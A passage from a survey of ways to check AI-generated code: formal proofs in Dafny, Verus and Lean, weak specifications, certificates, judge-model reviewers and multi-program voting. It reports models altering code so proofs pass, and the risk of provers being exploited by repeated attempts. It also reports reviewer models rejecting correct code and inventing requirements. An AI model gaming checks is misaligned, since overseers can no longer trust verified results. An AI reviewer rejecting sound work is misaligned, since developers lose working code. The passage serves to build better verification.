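The real account has to be separate from production and have strict limits on spending and permissions. Cleaning up is easier with CloudFormation, which groups the resources so the pipeline can delete them together. A failed Terraform deployment can leave resources behind, which may add charges or interfere with the next trial.

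An empty test account also can't reveal conflicts with existing production resources, such as a network address range already in use. Before the final deployment, the pipeline should generate a plan that lists the changes to the production account without carrying them out. It can then stop any plan that would delete a database unless the request calls for the deletion.

The results of these checks can also go out of date. When Nekrasov and colleagues ran the original benchmark's reference files, only 59% still produced a plan. In Vargas and colleagues' study, most files used version 6 of Terraform's Amazon plug-in, but some used version 5, so the same setting could be valid in one file and invalid in another. A pipeline should test and deploy with the same pinned version, and repeat the checks before upgrading.

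It also helps to record the stage at which each file fails, because the fixes differ. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) counts validation, plan and policy failures separately. Fixing an invented setting requires consulting the documentation, filling in a missing value requires asking the requester, and fixing a broken policy rule may require a different design.

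A trial deployment gives much better evidence if the pipeline inspects what it created. It can read back the cluster type or retention period and compare it with the requirements. It can also try connections that should fail, such as one from the internet to an internal port.

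## Proving code against a formal specification

Unlike a trial run, a *formal proof* can cover every input that a specification permits, including inputs nobody thought to test. The pipeline needs a specification written in logic and a *verifier*, a program that checks whether the code satisfies the specification. Models can write the code, the specification and the proof, but if the specification is wrong, the pipeline can accept a wrong program even when the proof is flawless.

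### What a verifier proves

A formal specification of a function, also called a contract, has two parts. The *precondition* defines the permitted inputs, and the *postcondition* defines what must be true of the result. In the notation of Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, with P for the precondition, Q for the postcondition and C for the program, the claim to prove is:

for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, C(x)) is true.

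Suppose the request is for a function that returns the largest number in a list. Here is a version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (result: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |nums| ==> nums[j] <= result
  ensures result in nums
{
  result := nums[0];
  for i := 1 to |nums|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> nums[j] <= result
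    invariant result in nums
  {
    if nums[i] > result { result := nums[i]; }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition that the list isn't empty. The `ensures` lines are the postcondition that no number in the list exceeds the result, and that the result is in the list. The `invariant` lines describe what is true at the start of each pass through the loop: the result is in the list and is at least as large as every number examined so far. The proof then has three steps:

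1. Before the first pass, the program has examined only the first number, and the result equals it, so the invariant is true.
2. If the invariant is true at the start of any pass, it is still true at the end, because the program replaces the result whenever it finds a larger number.
3. After the last pass, the program has examined the whole list, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

None of these steps depends on the length of the list or the numbers in it, so the proof covers every non-empty list. Dafny turns each step into a logical formula and passes it to an automatic solver. Dafny also proves that the program finishes and never reads outside the list. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. In Lean, a person or a model writes the proof, often with automatic help, and a small program called the *kernel* checks every step.

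### The same task with weaker postconditions

The verifier checks the code only against the contract it is given. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses the same task to show how little that contract can require. If `Max` has no postcondition, Dafny still checks that it finishes and stays within the list's bounds, but it accepts any result. If the only postcondition is that the result is at least 0, a program that always returns 0 passes verification, even though the correct result for [5, 3, 7] is 7.

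This table shows which answers each postcondition accepts:

| Postcondition | 7 for [5, 3, 7] (right) | 0 for [5, 3, 7] (wrong) | 5 for [5, 3, 7] (wrong) | 8 for [5, 3, 7] (wrong) | −2 for [−4, −2] (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| At least 0 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| No number in the list is larger | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts | accepts |
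| In the list | accepts | rejects | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| In the list, and no number in it is larger | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

Requiring a result of at least 0 allows wrong answers for most lists and rules out the correct answer for lists of negative numbers. A correct program would fail verification because it returns −2 for [−4, −2], while a program that always returns 0 would pass. A repair loop could therefore replace the correct program with the wrong one, just as checker-based repairs damaged correct simulation files when the specification was wrong.

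### Why a verifier may not find an answer

Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavior, such as returning the largest number in any non-empty list it receives. The only exceptions are behaviors that all programs have or that none have. An automatic verifier must therefore sometimes give a wrong verdict or fail to reach one. Verifiers such as Dafny are designed to avoid accepting wrong programs, so they fail to prove some correct ones.

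The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, as `Max` shows. Proofs usually fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a time limit or a missing hint. If the model left out the `invariant` lines, `Max` would work the same, but Dafny could no longer prove it correct.

Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, describe a function that adds each pair of neighbouring numbers in a list. They wanted to prove that its specification allows only one result. Dafny could prove that any two permitted results had the same length and the same numbers in the same places, but it didn't automatically prove that the lists were equal. A few extra lines of proof fixed this.

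Models that construct proofs also fail on true statements. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts write specifications for 164 programming problems, then asked models to prove that each specification accepted known correct answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, proved every case for only 50 of the problems. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones should do better.

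A pipeline should record "unknown" separately from "wrong". It can allow more time for the proof or ask the model for a better invariant, but it shouldn't let the model weaken the postcondition to make the proof succeed.

### Certificates for single answers

When it is too hard to prove a program correct for every input, the program can instead supply evidence for each answer. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) calls this evidence a *certificate*. A separate checker uses the certificate to confirm the answer, which usually takes much less work than finding it.

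One of the paper's examples is the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. Suppose a program returns 21 for 252 and 105, with the numbers −2 and 5 as its certificate. The checker does two calculations:

1. 252 / 21 = 12 and 105 / 21 = 5, so 21 divides both numbers.
2. −2 × 252 + 5 × 105 = −504 + 525 = 21.

Any number that divides both 252 and 105 must also divide the sum in the second calculation, which is 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. If the program had returned 7, which also divides both numbers, it could not have supplied a valid certificate, because multiples of 252 and 105 always add up to a multiple of 21 and never to 7.

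The checker doesn't need to examine the program, so an accepted answer is right even if a model wrote the program badly. The checker has to be correct, but it is short, and the paper also shows how to prove checkers correct. According to *Automation and Validation*, certificates also exist for some problems in optimisation, solving equations and finding prime numbers. Many other tasks have no convenient certificate. A valid certificate for the greatest common divisor would also prove the wrong thing if the request was really for the least common multiple.

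### How much verified programs have to prove

Vempaty and colleagues measured how often a verified program has a meaningful contract. They reproduced an existing pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny, the verifier checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, or 99.1%. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Another 3.4% had one that didn't refer to any rule in the separate specification file, and only 1.9% had one that did.

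Most of the programs (1,519) passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but only 1,270 passed a larger set of tests. At least 355 of the accepted programs (22%) must therefore have failed those.

The pipeline's prompt probably explains much of the result. Its worked example had no postcondition and listed expected results as statements that Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs, and the model followed that example. The researchers therefore see the problem as using the acceptance rate to measure correctness, rather than a defect in the pipeline.

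The other 98.1% of contracts weren't necessarily meaningless, because the researchers' test, which they call a binding check, looks only for a reference to a named rule in the specification file. The postcondition of `Max` above would fail because it states its requirements directly. A postcondition that referred to a rule called `IsMaximum` would pass, even if that rule only required the result to be at least 0. The binding check can find missing contracts in less than 10 milliseconds, but it can't determine whether a contract is right.

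The researchers also tested their own pipeline, which rejects any program that fails the binding check, on two sets of Rust problems. They then ran hidden tests on the programs that Dafny had fully verified.

| Problem set | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

An inadequate specification is one possible cause of these failures. Others include an error in translating Dafny to Rust, a fault in the code that runs the tests, and a wrong expected result. The study doesn't measure how much each contributed.

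A program can also be correct while its specification is too weak to show it. On VeriContest, 1,316 programs passed both verification and the hidden tests, but only 535 (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks on their preconditions and postconditions. This matters if a team plans to reuse the specification to check later versions of the program.

### Testing the specification

This table shows several ways to test a specification before relying on a proof, applied to the faulty postcondition that the largest number must be at least 0.

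| Test | What it does | Result for "at least 0" |
|---|---|---|
| Triviality | Tries to prove that no input is permitted or that every result is | Finds nothing, because the postcondition rejects −1 |
| Known answers | Tries the specification on right and wrong answers | It accepts 0 for [5, 3, 7] |
| Second program | Looks for two programs that satisfy the specification but give different results | One always returns 0, the other always returns 1 |
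| Reference | Tries to prove that the specification is equivalent to a trusted one | The proof fails |

Like Verus-SpecGym, described earlier, *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) uses known answers. It works on Java and scores the precondition and postcondition separately. For each test, it replaces the function's body with a fixed input and output, then has the verifier try to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the case is undecided and doesn't affect the score.

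One tested function swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. A model's specification required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would satisfy it. The precondition also excluded "~", which the function handles correctly. Acceptance by a Dafny-style verifier would reveal neither fault, but separate scores show that the postcondition needs to be stricter and the precondition looser.

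The researchers scored 14,934 specifications that a verifier had accepted, most of them written by models and the rest by two older tools. Only 35.6% accepted at least three-quarters of the right answers and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Many of the models are old, but the scores also helped a recent one, GPT-6.1 Sol. Running in Codex, it wrote specifications that met this standard for 60% of the tasks in one benchmark without the scores and 75% with them. The final evaluation used cases the agent had not seen.

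Testing the precondition is also important. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification whose postcondition accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded every input the program needed to handle. Testing only the postcondition would have given the specification a perfect score.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these tests on the same 7,081 Verus programs. Models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, had written the programs' specifications and proofs, and the verifier had accepted them.

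| Test | Programs flagged |
|---|---|
| Triviality | 104 (1.5%) |
| Known answers | 1,672 (23.6%) |
| Comparison with a reference specification | 3,765 (53.2%) |

Only 42.3% completed all three tests without a flag. Triviality tests are worth running because they need neither examples nor a reference, but most weak specifications aren't completely empty. One specification in the study, for a function that returns the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. If the collection contained [1, 2] and [3], it would accept [9].

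A flag from the comparison with a reference is weaker evidence than a failed example, because it means only that the verifier couldn't prove the two specifications equivalent. More than half of the flagged programs had no other evidence against them. The references can also be wrong. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious references out of 762 and found likely defects in 36. After they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 programs that had failed the comparison with it were equivalent to it.

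Examples with known answers also have to be varied enough to detect errors in a specification. The researchers took 395 specifications that were provably equivalent to their references and made 943 altered versions. The examples detected 82% of these. In one altered version, the researchers removed the rule that a number N must be greater than 0. The examples did not detect the change because every invalid input also broke another rule. Each invalid example should therefore break only one rule where possible.

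### Searching for a different program

DafnyCert uses programs instead of examples to look for gaps in a specification. It calls a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one result for each permitted input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some input. It works like this:

1. It tries to prove that any two results satisfying the postcondition for the same input must be equal. If this succeeds, the specification is strong.
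2. If the proof fails, it makes small changes to the program, and also tries replacing the whole body with a default result.
3. It keeps the changed programs that still satisfy the specification.
4. It runs the original and changed programs on the same inputs until two results differ. The changed program and that input then prove that the specification is weak.

In one benchmark task, a function had to find how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap exceeded a given maximum. The postcondition only required the result to be at least 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original program returned 462. DafnyCert replaced the body with a program that always returned 0, and Dafny accepted that too.

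Silva and colleagues applied the method to 3,910 verified functions from two benchmarks and found that 3,323 had weak specifications. One benchmark labelled specifications according to how a language model had generated them. Of its 359 single-function files with specifications labelled strong, 252 (70.2%) had weak ones. People labelled the specifications in the other benchmark, and they marked 19 weak ones as strong.

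The same kind of gap can exist in a carefully verified system. Silva and colleagues describe earlier research on IronFleet, a distributed system written in Dafny. The code prevented the same request from taking effect twice, but the specification didn't require this. When researchers removed the protection, the program still passed verification.

A weak specification is sometimes correct. If two lists in a collection tie for shortest, either may be a good answer, and the specification should allow both. A postcondition for `Max` that described the smallest number would be wrong, but DafnyCert would correctly classify it as strong. A person still has to compare the result with the intent, but a concrete pair of answers such as 462 and 0 is much easier to judge than a page of logic.

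### Checking that the proof is about the right program

A model can also make a proof easier by changing the program or the inputs the proof has to cover. Of the verified specifications that Misu and colleagues examined, 5.6% came with altered code. In most of these, the model had changed the function's body, so the proof applied to a different program.

DafnyCert's validator has several protections that a pipeline could copy. It compares the file with the original byte for byte, apart from marked areas where the proof may go. In those areas, it rejects statements that tell Dafny to assume something without proof. It also tests strong specifications for contradictory assumptions, because a contradiction makes it possible to prove anything. It adds a plainly false statement and runs the verifier again, and if Dafny proves that statement, the validator rejects the file. A failure to prove it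 is some evidence that the assumptions are consistent, but not a guarantee.

Contradictory specifications are a practical problem. Houdini, one of the older tools in Misu and colleagues' study, produced specifications that passed verification for 94% of the tasks in one benchmark. It starts with many possible rules and removes those that the verifier disproves. But the verifier never disproves a precondition, so incompatible preconditions accumulate. Across both benchmarks, about 91% of Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition excluded every valid input, so verifying them could not reveal an error in the program.

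A precondition can also exclude only the inputs that cause errors, which is harder to notice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, found this risk when models prepared code for a static analyser, a tool that can prove a program free of certain errors without running it. Analysing all of Linux precisely would take too long, so the model writes a *harness*, a small program that sets up the relevant part of the code and its inputs.

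In one Android driver, the code rejects any input greater than 16 and then uses the input to control a loop that writes to a list of 16 entries. The check doesn't reject negative values, and the input is a signed 64-bit number. The value −4,294,967,279 therefore passes, becomes 17 when the program converts it to a 32-bit number, and makes the loop write past the end of the list. A model could write a harness that limits the input to between 0 and 16, which is a reasonable range for normal inputs. The analyser would then correctly prove that the harness has no error, even though the driver still has the bug.

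The EVIDENT system therefore doesn't let the model choose ranges for the important numeric inputs. It allows every value of each input's type and checks that the harness includes the steps the suspicious value passes through. If a check fails, the model has to revise the harness. The system dismisses a warning only if the harness passes these checks and the analyser rules out the error.

EVIDENT was tested on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. With four models, it dismissed 78 to 102 of the false alarms and none of the real bugs. When GPT-5.5 made the final decision in the comparison methods, it dismissed more false alarms but also 11 to 18 of the real bugs. EVIDENT's checks don't prove that a harness preserves every way to trigger an error, and with only 40 real bugs, the experiment could have missed a failure rate of several per cent.

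### Trusting the tools

A proof also depends on the software that checks it and on everything between the proved program and the running one. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that relying on a proof about a Lean program requires trusting Lean's kernel, which checks the proof, and that applying the proof to the compiled program also requires trusting the compiler.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a version of the zlib compression library that AI agents wrote in Lean. The agents proved, among other things, that compressing and then decompressing any data under 1 gigabyte returns the original. This property would also hold for a program that never compressed anything, so it can't be the whole specification of a compressor.

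The essay reports that Claude tested the library with more than 105 million generated inputs. Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but found two faults outside the proofs. The part that reads archive files had no proofs, and a 156-byte file could make it request more memory than the computer had. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. A very large requested size could overflow to a small number, so the runtime reserved too little memory and then wrote past the end of it.

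The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, an AI-assisted project produced a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof worked only because of a kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed within an hour of receiving a report with a small example. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that an independent checker, nanoda, didn't have the same bug, although it had recently had a different one that someone could exploit with a dishonest proof.

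Such bugs are rare, and *Automation and Validation* argues that people are far more likely to prove the wrong statement than to be misled by the prover. But a model that makes thousands of attempts to get a proof accepted may find a weakness that an honest person would never encounter. For high-risk uses, The Lean Language Reference recommends writing the statement separately in a trusted environment and checking the submitted proof with the comparator tool. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, comparator guarantees that the proof is of the original statement, uses only permitted axioms, and is accepted by the kernel, as long as comparator's own assumptions hold. A pipeline can also run nanoda, so that a false proof would have to get past two separately written checkers.

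## Using models as reviewers and comparing several answers

A proof needs a formal specification, and most tests need an expected result. A pipeline that has neither can still use a judge model to check whether an output fits the request, or have a model write several programs and compare what they do. Both methods are easy to add because they need little besides the request. But models often make the same mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong answer.

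### How often reviewers reject correct code

Jin and Chen (March 2026) reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that judge models often reject correct code. They gave five models short Python functions, each in a correct and a buggy version, and asked whether the code met a written requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, and the longest also asked for an explanation and a fix. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on one set of problems rose from 26% to 73%. In 48% of the false rejections, the models labeled the logic as wrong, often without giving an input that would show the error, and in another 14% they added a requirement of their own.

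*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the study in November 2026 with six newer models and added Java versions of some of the programs. The rates were much lower and fell further as Farrag corrected the benchmark.

| Correct programs that the models rejected | Verdict only (%) | With explanation and fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, average of five models | 41.9 | 60.7 |
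| Replication, same programs, labels and scoring | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Replication, after an audit against stronger tests | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Replication, after checking disputed programs by hand-built examples | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The drop between the first two rows probably comes mostly from better models, although the settings also changed. Much of the rest comes from faulty labels. Each program in the benchmark is labeled correct or buggy, and a wrong label makes an accurate review look like a mistake.

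One cause was a set of tests that never ran. For the factory function from earlier, the equivalent would be:

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate(5) == True
```

This code defines a test but doesn't run it. Without a line that calls it, such as `check(in_tolerance)`, every program that loads will pass. In one of the three benchmarks, 252 buggy programs passed this way. When Farrag ran the assertions, all 252 failed, and so did 26 of the 533 entries labelled correct. Those 533 entries covered only 91 tasks, so one bad label could count against a reviewer several times.

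Stronger tests also missed some bad labels. Farrag searched for inputs that would break programs labeled "correct" that reviewers had rejected, and found defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit. Many were Java translations with faults such as integer overflow. In one batch of 39 newly confirmed defects, a reviewer had already named 29. Because the search focused on rejected programs, the final rates may be slightly too low.

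The six models accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs with either prompt. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs were buggy, a reviewer that explained each rejection and provided a fix would reject 9.9 of the buggy programs and 5.3 of the correct ones, so about a third of its rejections would be wrong. A reviewer asked only for a verdict would reject 3.3 of the correct programs, but the developer would get no explanation or fix.

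When a model rejected a buggy program, its suggested fix passed the task's tests 93% of the time, or 85% on the two strongest test suites. But when a model rejected a correct program, its fix failed the tests or didn't run in 29% of cases. A repair loop that applies every suggested fix will therefore break some working code.

### Getting a more useful verdict

In Jin and Chen's prompts, the model gives its verdict before its explanation. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested whether this order matters. Twelve models reviewed 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Each pair had a correct and a buggy version of the same design, and the models saw one version at a time.

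| Reviewer | Buggy modules accepted (%) | Correct modules rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 41.2 |

Eleven of the twelve models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but the share of correct modules they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. In some rejections the models misapplied Verilog's rules, and in others they invented requirements about timing or coding style.

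The original format put the verdict before the reason. In that format, Gemma 4 approved one module and then wrote in its explanation that the module was buggy. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points for three of the models that over-rejected. Telling them to trace the logic step by step didn't help if the verdict still came first, but the two changes together raised accuracy by 11 to 16 points. The changes had little effect on models that already reasoned at length before answering.

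A correct rejection also doesn't prove that the reviewer found the fault. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

Giving the reviewer tools may not solve this. Farrag let a coding agent, GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, execute code while reviewing 300 short Python programs. The agent accepted none of the buggy programs but rejected 18% of the correct ones. In 168 of the 171 reviews where it ran commands, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so these runs gave no evidence that the original program was wrong.

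A pipeline should ask the reviewer model for a specific input on which the program fails, then run the program on that input and compare the result with the requirements.

Jin and Chen propose a filter that uses the reviewer's fix in a similar way. It runs the original program and the fix on the same inputs and overturns the rejection if they behave identically or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's replication, the filter overturned 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct, but it let through 11 buggy programs that the reviewers had caught.

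### From short functions to whole projects

The 1% false acceptance rate came from short functions, most of them with planted bugs. Planted bugs seem easier to find than the ones models make. Mahmud compared the two kinds on the same 42 circuit designs. Across all 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 model-made bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. A planted bug often changes a single symbol, such as `>` to `<`, while a model-made bug is part of code that otherwise fits together.

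A short function also lets the reviewer see everything relevant at once, while a change to a large project may depend on code in other files and may leave out a whole requirement. Some of the planted bugs do remove a step, but a missing line in a ten-line function is much easier to notice than a patch's failure to update a second module. Judge models already had trouble with omissions in clinical notes and lists of answers.

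In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested judges on patches that 35 versions of a coding agent wrote for 250 SWE-bench Verified problems. The judges saw the project's name, the problem report and the patch, but not the surrounding code or the test results. The table gives each judge's median rates across the 35 versions, counting a patch as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

| Judge | False acceptance (%) | False rejection (%) |
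|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0 | 13.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0 | 22.2 |

Here the judges' main error was accepting wrong code. Suppose 60 of 100 patches are correct and GPT-6 Sol reviews them at these rates. It would accept about 47 correct patches and 16 wrong ones, so about a quarter of the accepted patches would be wrong, compared with 40% before the review. It would also reject about 13 correct patches.

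The benchmark's tests are unreliable too, so some of these false acceptances may have been correct patches. To check this, Li had GPT-5.5 compare a sample of the patches with the developers' fixes. Its verdicts differed from the test results for 23% of the failed patches that most of the judges had accepted. Adjusting for such errors lowered the average false acceptance rates by only 2 to 4 percentage points.

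The judges also accepted wrong patches from stronger agents more often. On the same problems, the false acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. A team therefore can't assume that a judge's error rates on one agent's patches will hold after the agent is upgraded. In one case, a new configuration's solve rate was 0.4 points lower according to the tests, but two judges rated it 8.0 and 9.6 points better. Correcting the judges' scores with error rates from the previous version raised the average error of the comparisons from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

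Judges may do better on narrower questions. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) tested a judge on patches for Linux kernel crashes. Researchers had already compared patches for 79 bugs with the developers' fixes by hand, and the judge agreed with their verdicts about 90% of the time. One common type of bad patch exits a function before the line that crashes, so the crash test passes but the underlying fault remains. A review can catch patches like this.

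### Grouping programs by what they do

Instead of asking for an opinion, a pipeline can generate many programs and see whether they behave alike. Ravuri (2025), in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, a master's thesis at MIT, does this as follows:

1. A model writes many programs for the same request, each in a separate attempt.
2. A model also writes test inputs, without expected results.
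3. The pipeline runs every program on every input and records the outputs.
4. It puts programs with identical outputs in the same group.
5. If the largest group contains a large enough share of the programs, the pipeline returns one of them. Otherwise it returns no answer.

The idea behind comparing several programs is that correct ones give the same outputs, however they are written, while random mistakes give different outputs. This fails when many of the programs contain the same mistake.

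One of Ravuri's test problems was to sort a list of whole numbers by the sum of their digits. The request didn't explain how to treat a negative number such as −12. Suppose a model writes ten programs, with the following results:

| Digit sum of −12 | Programs | Result for 30, 11 | Result for 2, −12 | Result for 0, −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | 6 | 11, 30 | 2, −12 | 0, −12 |
| −1 + 2 = 1 | 3 | 11, 30 | −12, 2 | 0, −12 |
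| −(1 + 2) = −3 | 1 | 11, 30 | −12, 2 | −12, 0 |

In the benchmark, the minus sign applies only to the first digit, so the three programs in the middle row are right. The pipeline would choose one of the six programs that ignore the sign, with 60% confidence. If the inputs had contained only positive numbers, all ten programs would have formed a single group and the confidence would have been 100%.

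The counts here are invented, but GPT-4o did misunderstand this problem. It gave wrong answers with high confidence on this and three other problems in the same benchmark. When Ravuri added a clarifying sentence to each request, the model answered all four correctly with high confidence. In cases like this, the most useful result may be the input on which the groups differ. The requester can answer "Which should come first, 2 or −12?" much more easily than "Is the request complete?"

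More inputs make the pipeline less likely to put two different programs in the same group. If the programs' outputs differ on a share δ of possible inputs, m random inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)^m. For a difference that affects 1% of inputs, 100 random inputs miss it 37% of the time and 500 miss it less than 1% of the time. More programs give a better estimate of how common each behaviour is. But if 60% of the model's programs ignore the minus sign, generating a thousand of them will only make the estimate of that 60% more precise.

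Ravuri also tested the method on 212 harder problems, with 50 programs each from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. A randomly chosen program was correct 35% of the time, and the largest group was correct 51% of the time. With a threshold that kept errors to about 2%, the method answered 36.8% of the problems. With a stricter threshold, it made no errors but answered only 33 problems (15.6%). Ravuri chose both thresholds after seeing the results, so errors on new problems could be higher. Even if the stricter threshold had been chosen beforehand, 33 correct answers out of 33 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

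Ravuri excluded seven other problems from these figures because they had more than one valid output. Correct programs for such problems can fall into different groups, so the largest group is a poor guide to correctness.

### Checking an answer from another direction

If many of a model's programs for a problem share a mistake, generating more of them won't expose it. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead have the model solve a related problem that needs a different algorithm, and then check whether the two solutions are consistent with each other.

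One of their problems gives a text with question marks, such as `ab??e`, and a target, such as `abcde`. The program must replace each question mark with a letter so that the target's letters appear in the text in the right order, or report that this is impossible. GPT-4o wrote a correct program only 7% of the time. Its most common wrong program, which it wrote 23% of the time, reported some solvable inputs as impossible, including this one. Choosing the largest group would therefore return a wrong program.

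Dai and colleagues' tool creates two related problems. The first is to list every valid way to fill in the question marks. The reverse problem is to list every target that a completed version would satisfy, given that version and the original text. If a program for the first problem finds no way to reach `abcde`, but a program for the reverse problem lists `abcde` as a target for the completed text `abcde`, at least one of them must be wrong. The tool keeps programs that give consistent results in both directions and uses them to check the original candidates. In this case, it rejected the common wrong program and selected a correct one.

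The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generating 30 programs per problem. Programs that agreed with a solution to the reverse problem were correct about 16 percentage points more often than programs that passed the best competing check. When the methods could decline to answer, this method's answers were correct about 7 percentage points more often than answers chosen by a simple rule requiring at least half the programs to agree.

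The largest group was wrong in 52% of the runs, mostly because none of the 30 programs was correct. When at least one program was correct, a wrong group was still the largest 12% of the time.

Reversing the problem doesn't always produce an independent check. Among the method's failures, 17% came from matching errors in both directions, often because the model had solved the reverse problem by calling a solution to the original one. In 51%, the model couldn't solve the reverse problem, so the method missed a correct answer. The method also used about five times as many tokens as choosing the largest group of answers.

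### Why separate programs fail together

Engineers tried combining separately written programs long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail on about three inputs in a million.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write the same missile-defence program without communicating, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than independence would predict.

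In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents, using five coding tools, models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran these programs on a million random inputs. On 429 of these inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

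Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Part of the program must decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred halfway between the first two. But many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, those programs wrongly conclude that the points don't fit, and two of them will outvote a correct third program.

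Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, compared with 419 for the worst group. Voting removed the errors that only one program made but couldn't remove the shared mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the same effect on 224 programming problems with 12 models. If two programs each fail 10 of 50 tests, independent failures would overlap on an average of 10 × 10 / 50 = 2 tests. The measured overlaps were much larger than independence would predict. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less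 than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

Repeated reviews have the same weakness. Mahmud had three models review each circuit module five times. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the modules, and taking its majority verdict didn't improve accuracy. A vote among three models from different companies was 97.4% accurate, the same as the best single reviewer.

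### Signals inside the model

A pipeline with access to a model's internal calculations can look for signs of an error before running the code. Voronkova and colleagues built a detector, CodeTD, that does this using *attention maps*, which record how strongly the model connects each token to the tokens before it. They hypothesized that code is more likely to be wrong if its tokens connect only weakly to the request. CodeTD measures these connections throughout the model, and a separate classifier learns which patterns tend to accompany wrong programs.

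The table shows the detector's accuracy on programs written by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small older model. Accuracy is measured as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen correct program a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) | BigCodeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTD | 86.4 | 81.2 | 69.2 |
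| Length of the program | 58.5 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| Asking the model to check its own answer | 57.3 | 51.0 | 52.9 |

CodeTD did worst on BigCodeBench, the most realistic of the three benchmarks. It also did worse when the researchers trained it on one benchmark and tested it on another. A score of 69% is too low for accepting or rejecting a program, but it could help decide which programs to test first.

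The classifier needs examples of correct and wrong programs to learn from, and companies don't normally give customers access to the attention maps of their closed models. A possible workaround is to run the finished program through an open model and use that model's attention maps instead. Voronkova and colleagues found that this can work on code written by another open model, but they didn't test it on code from the leading closed models.

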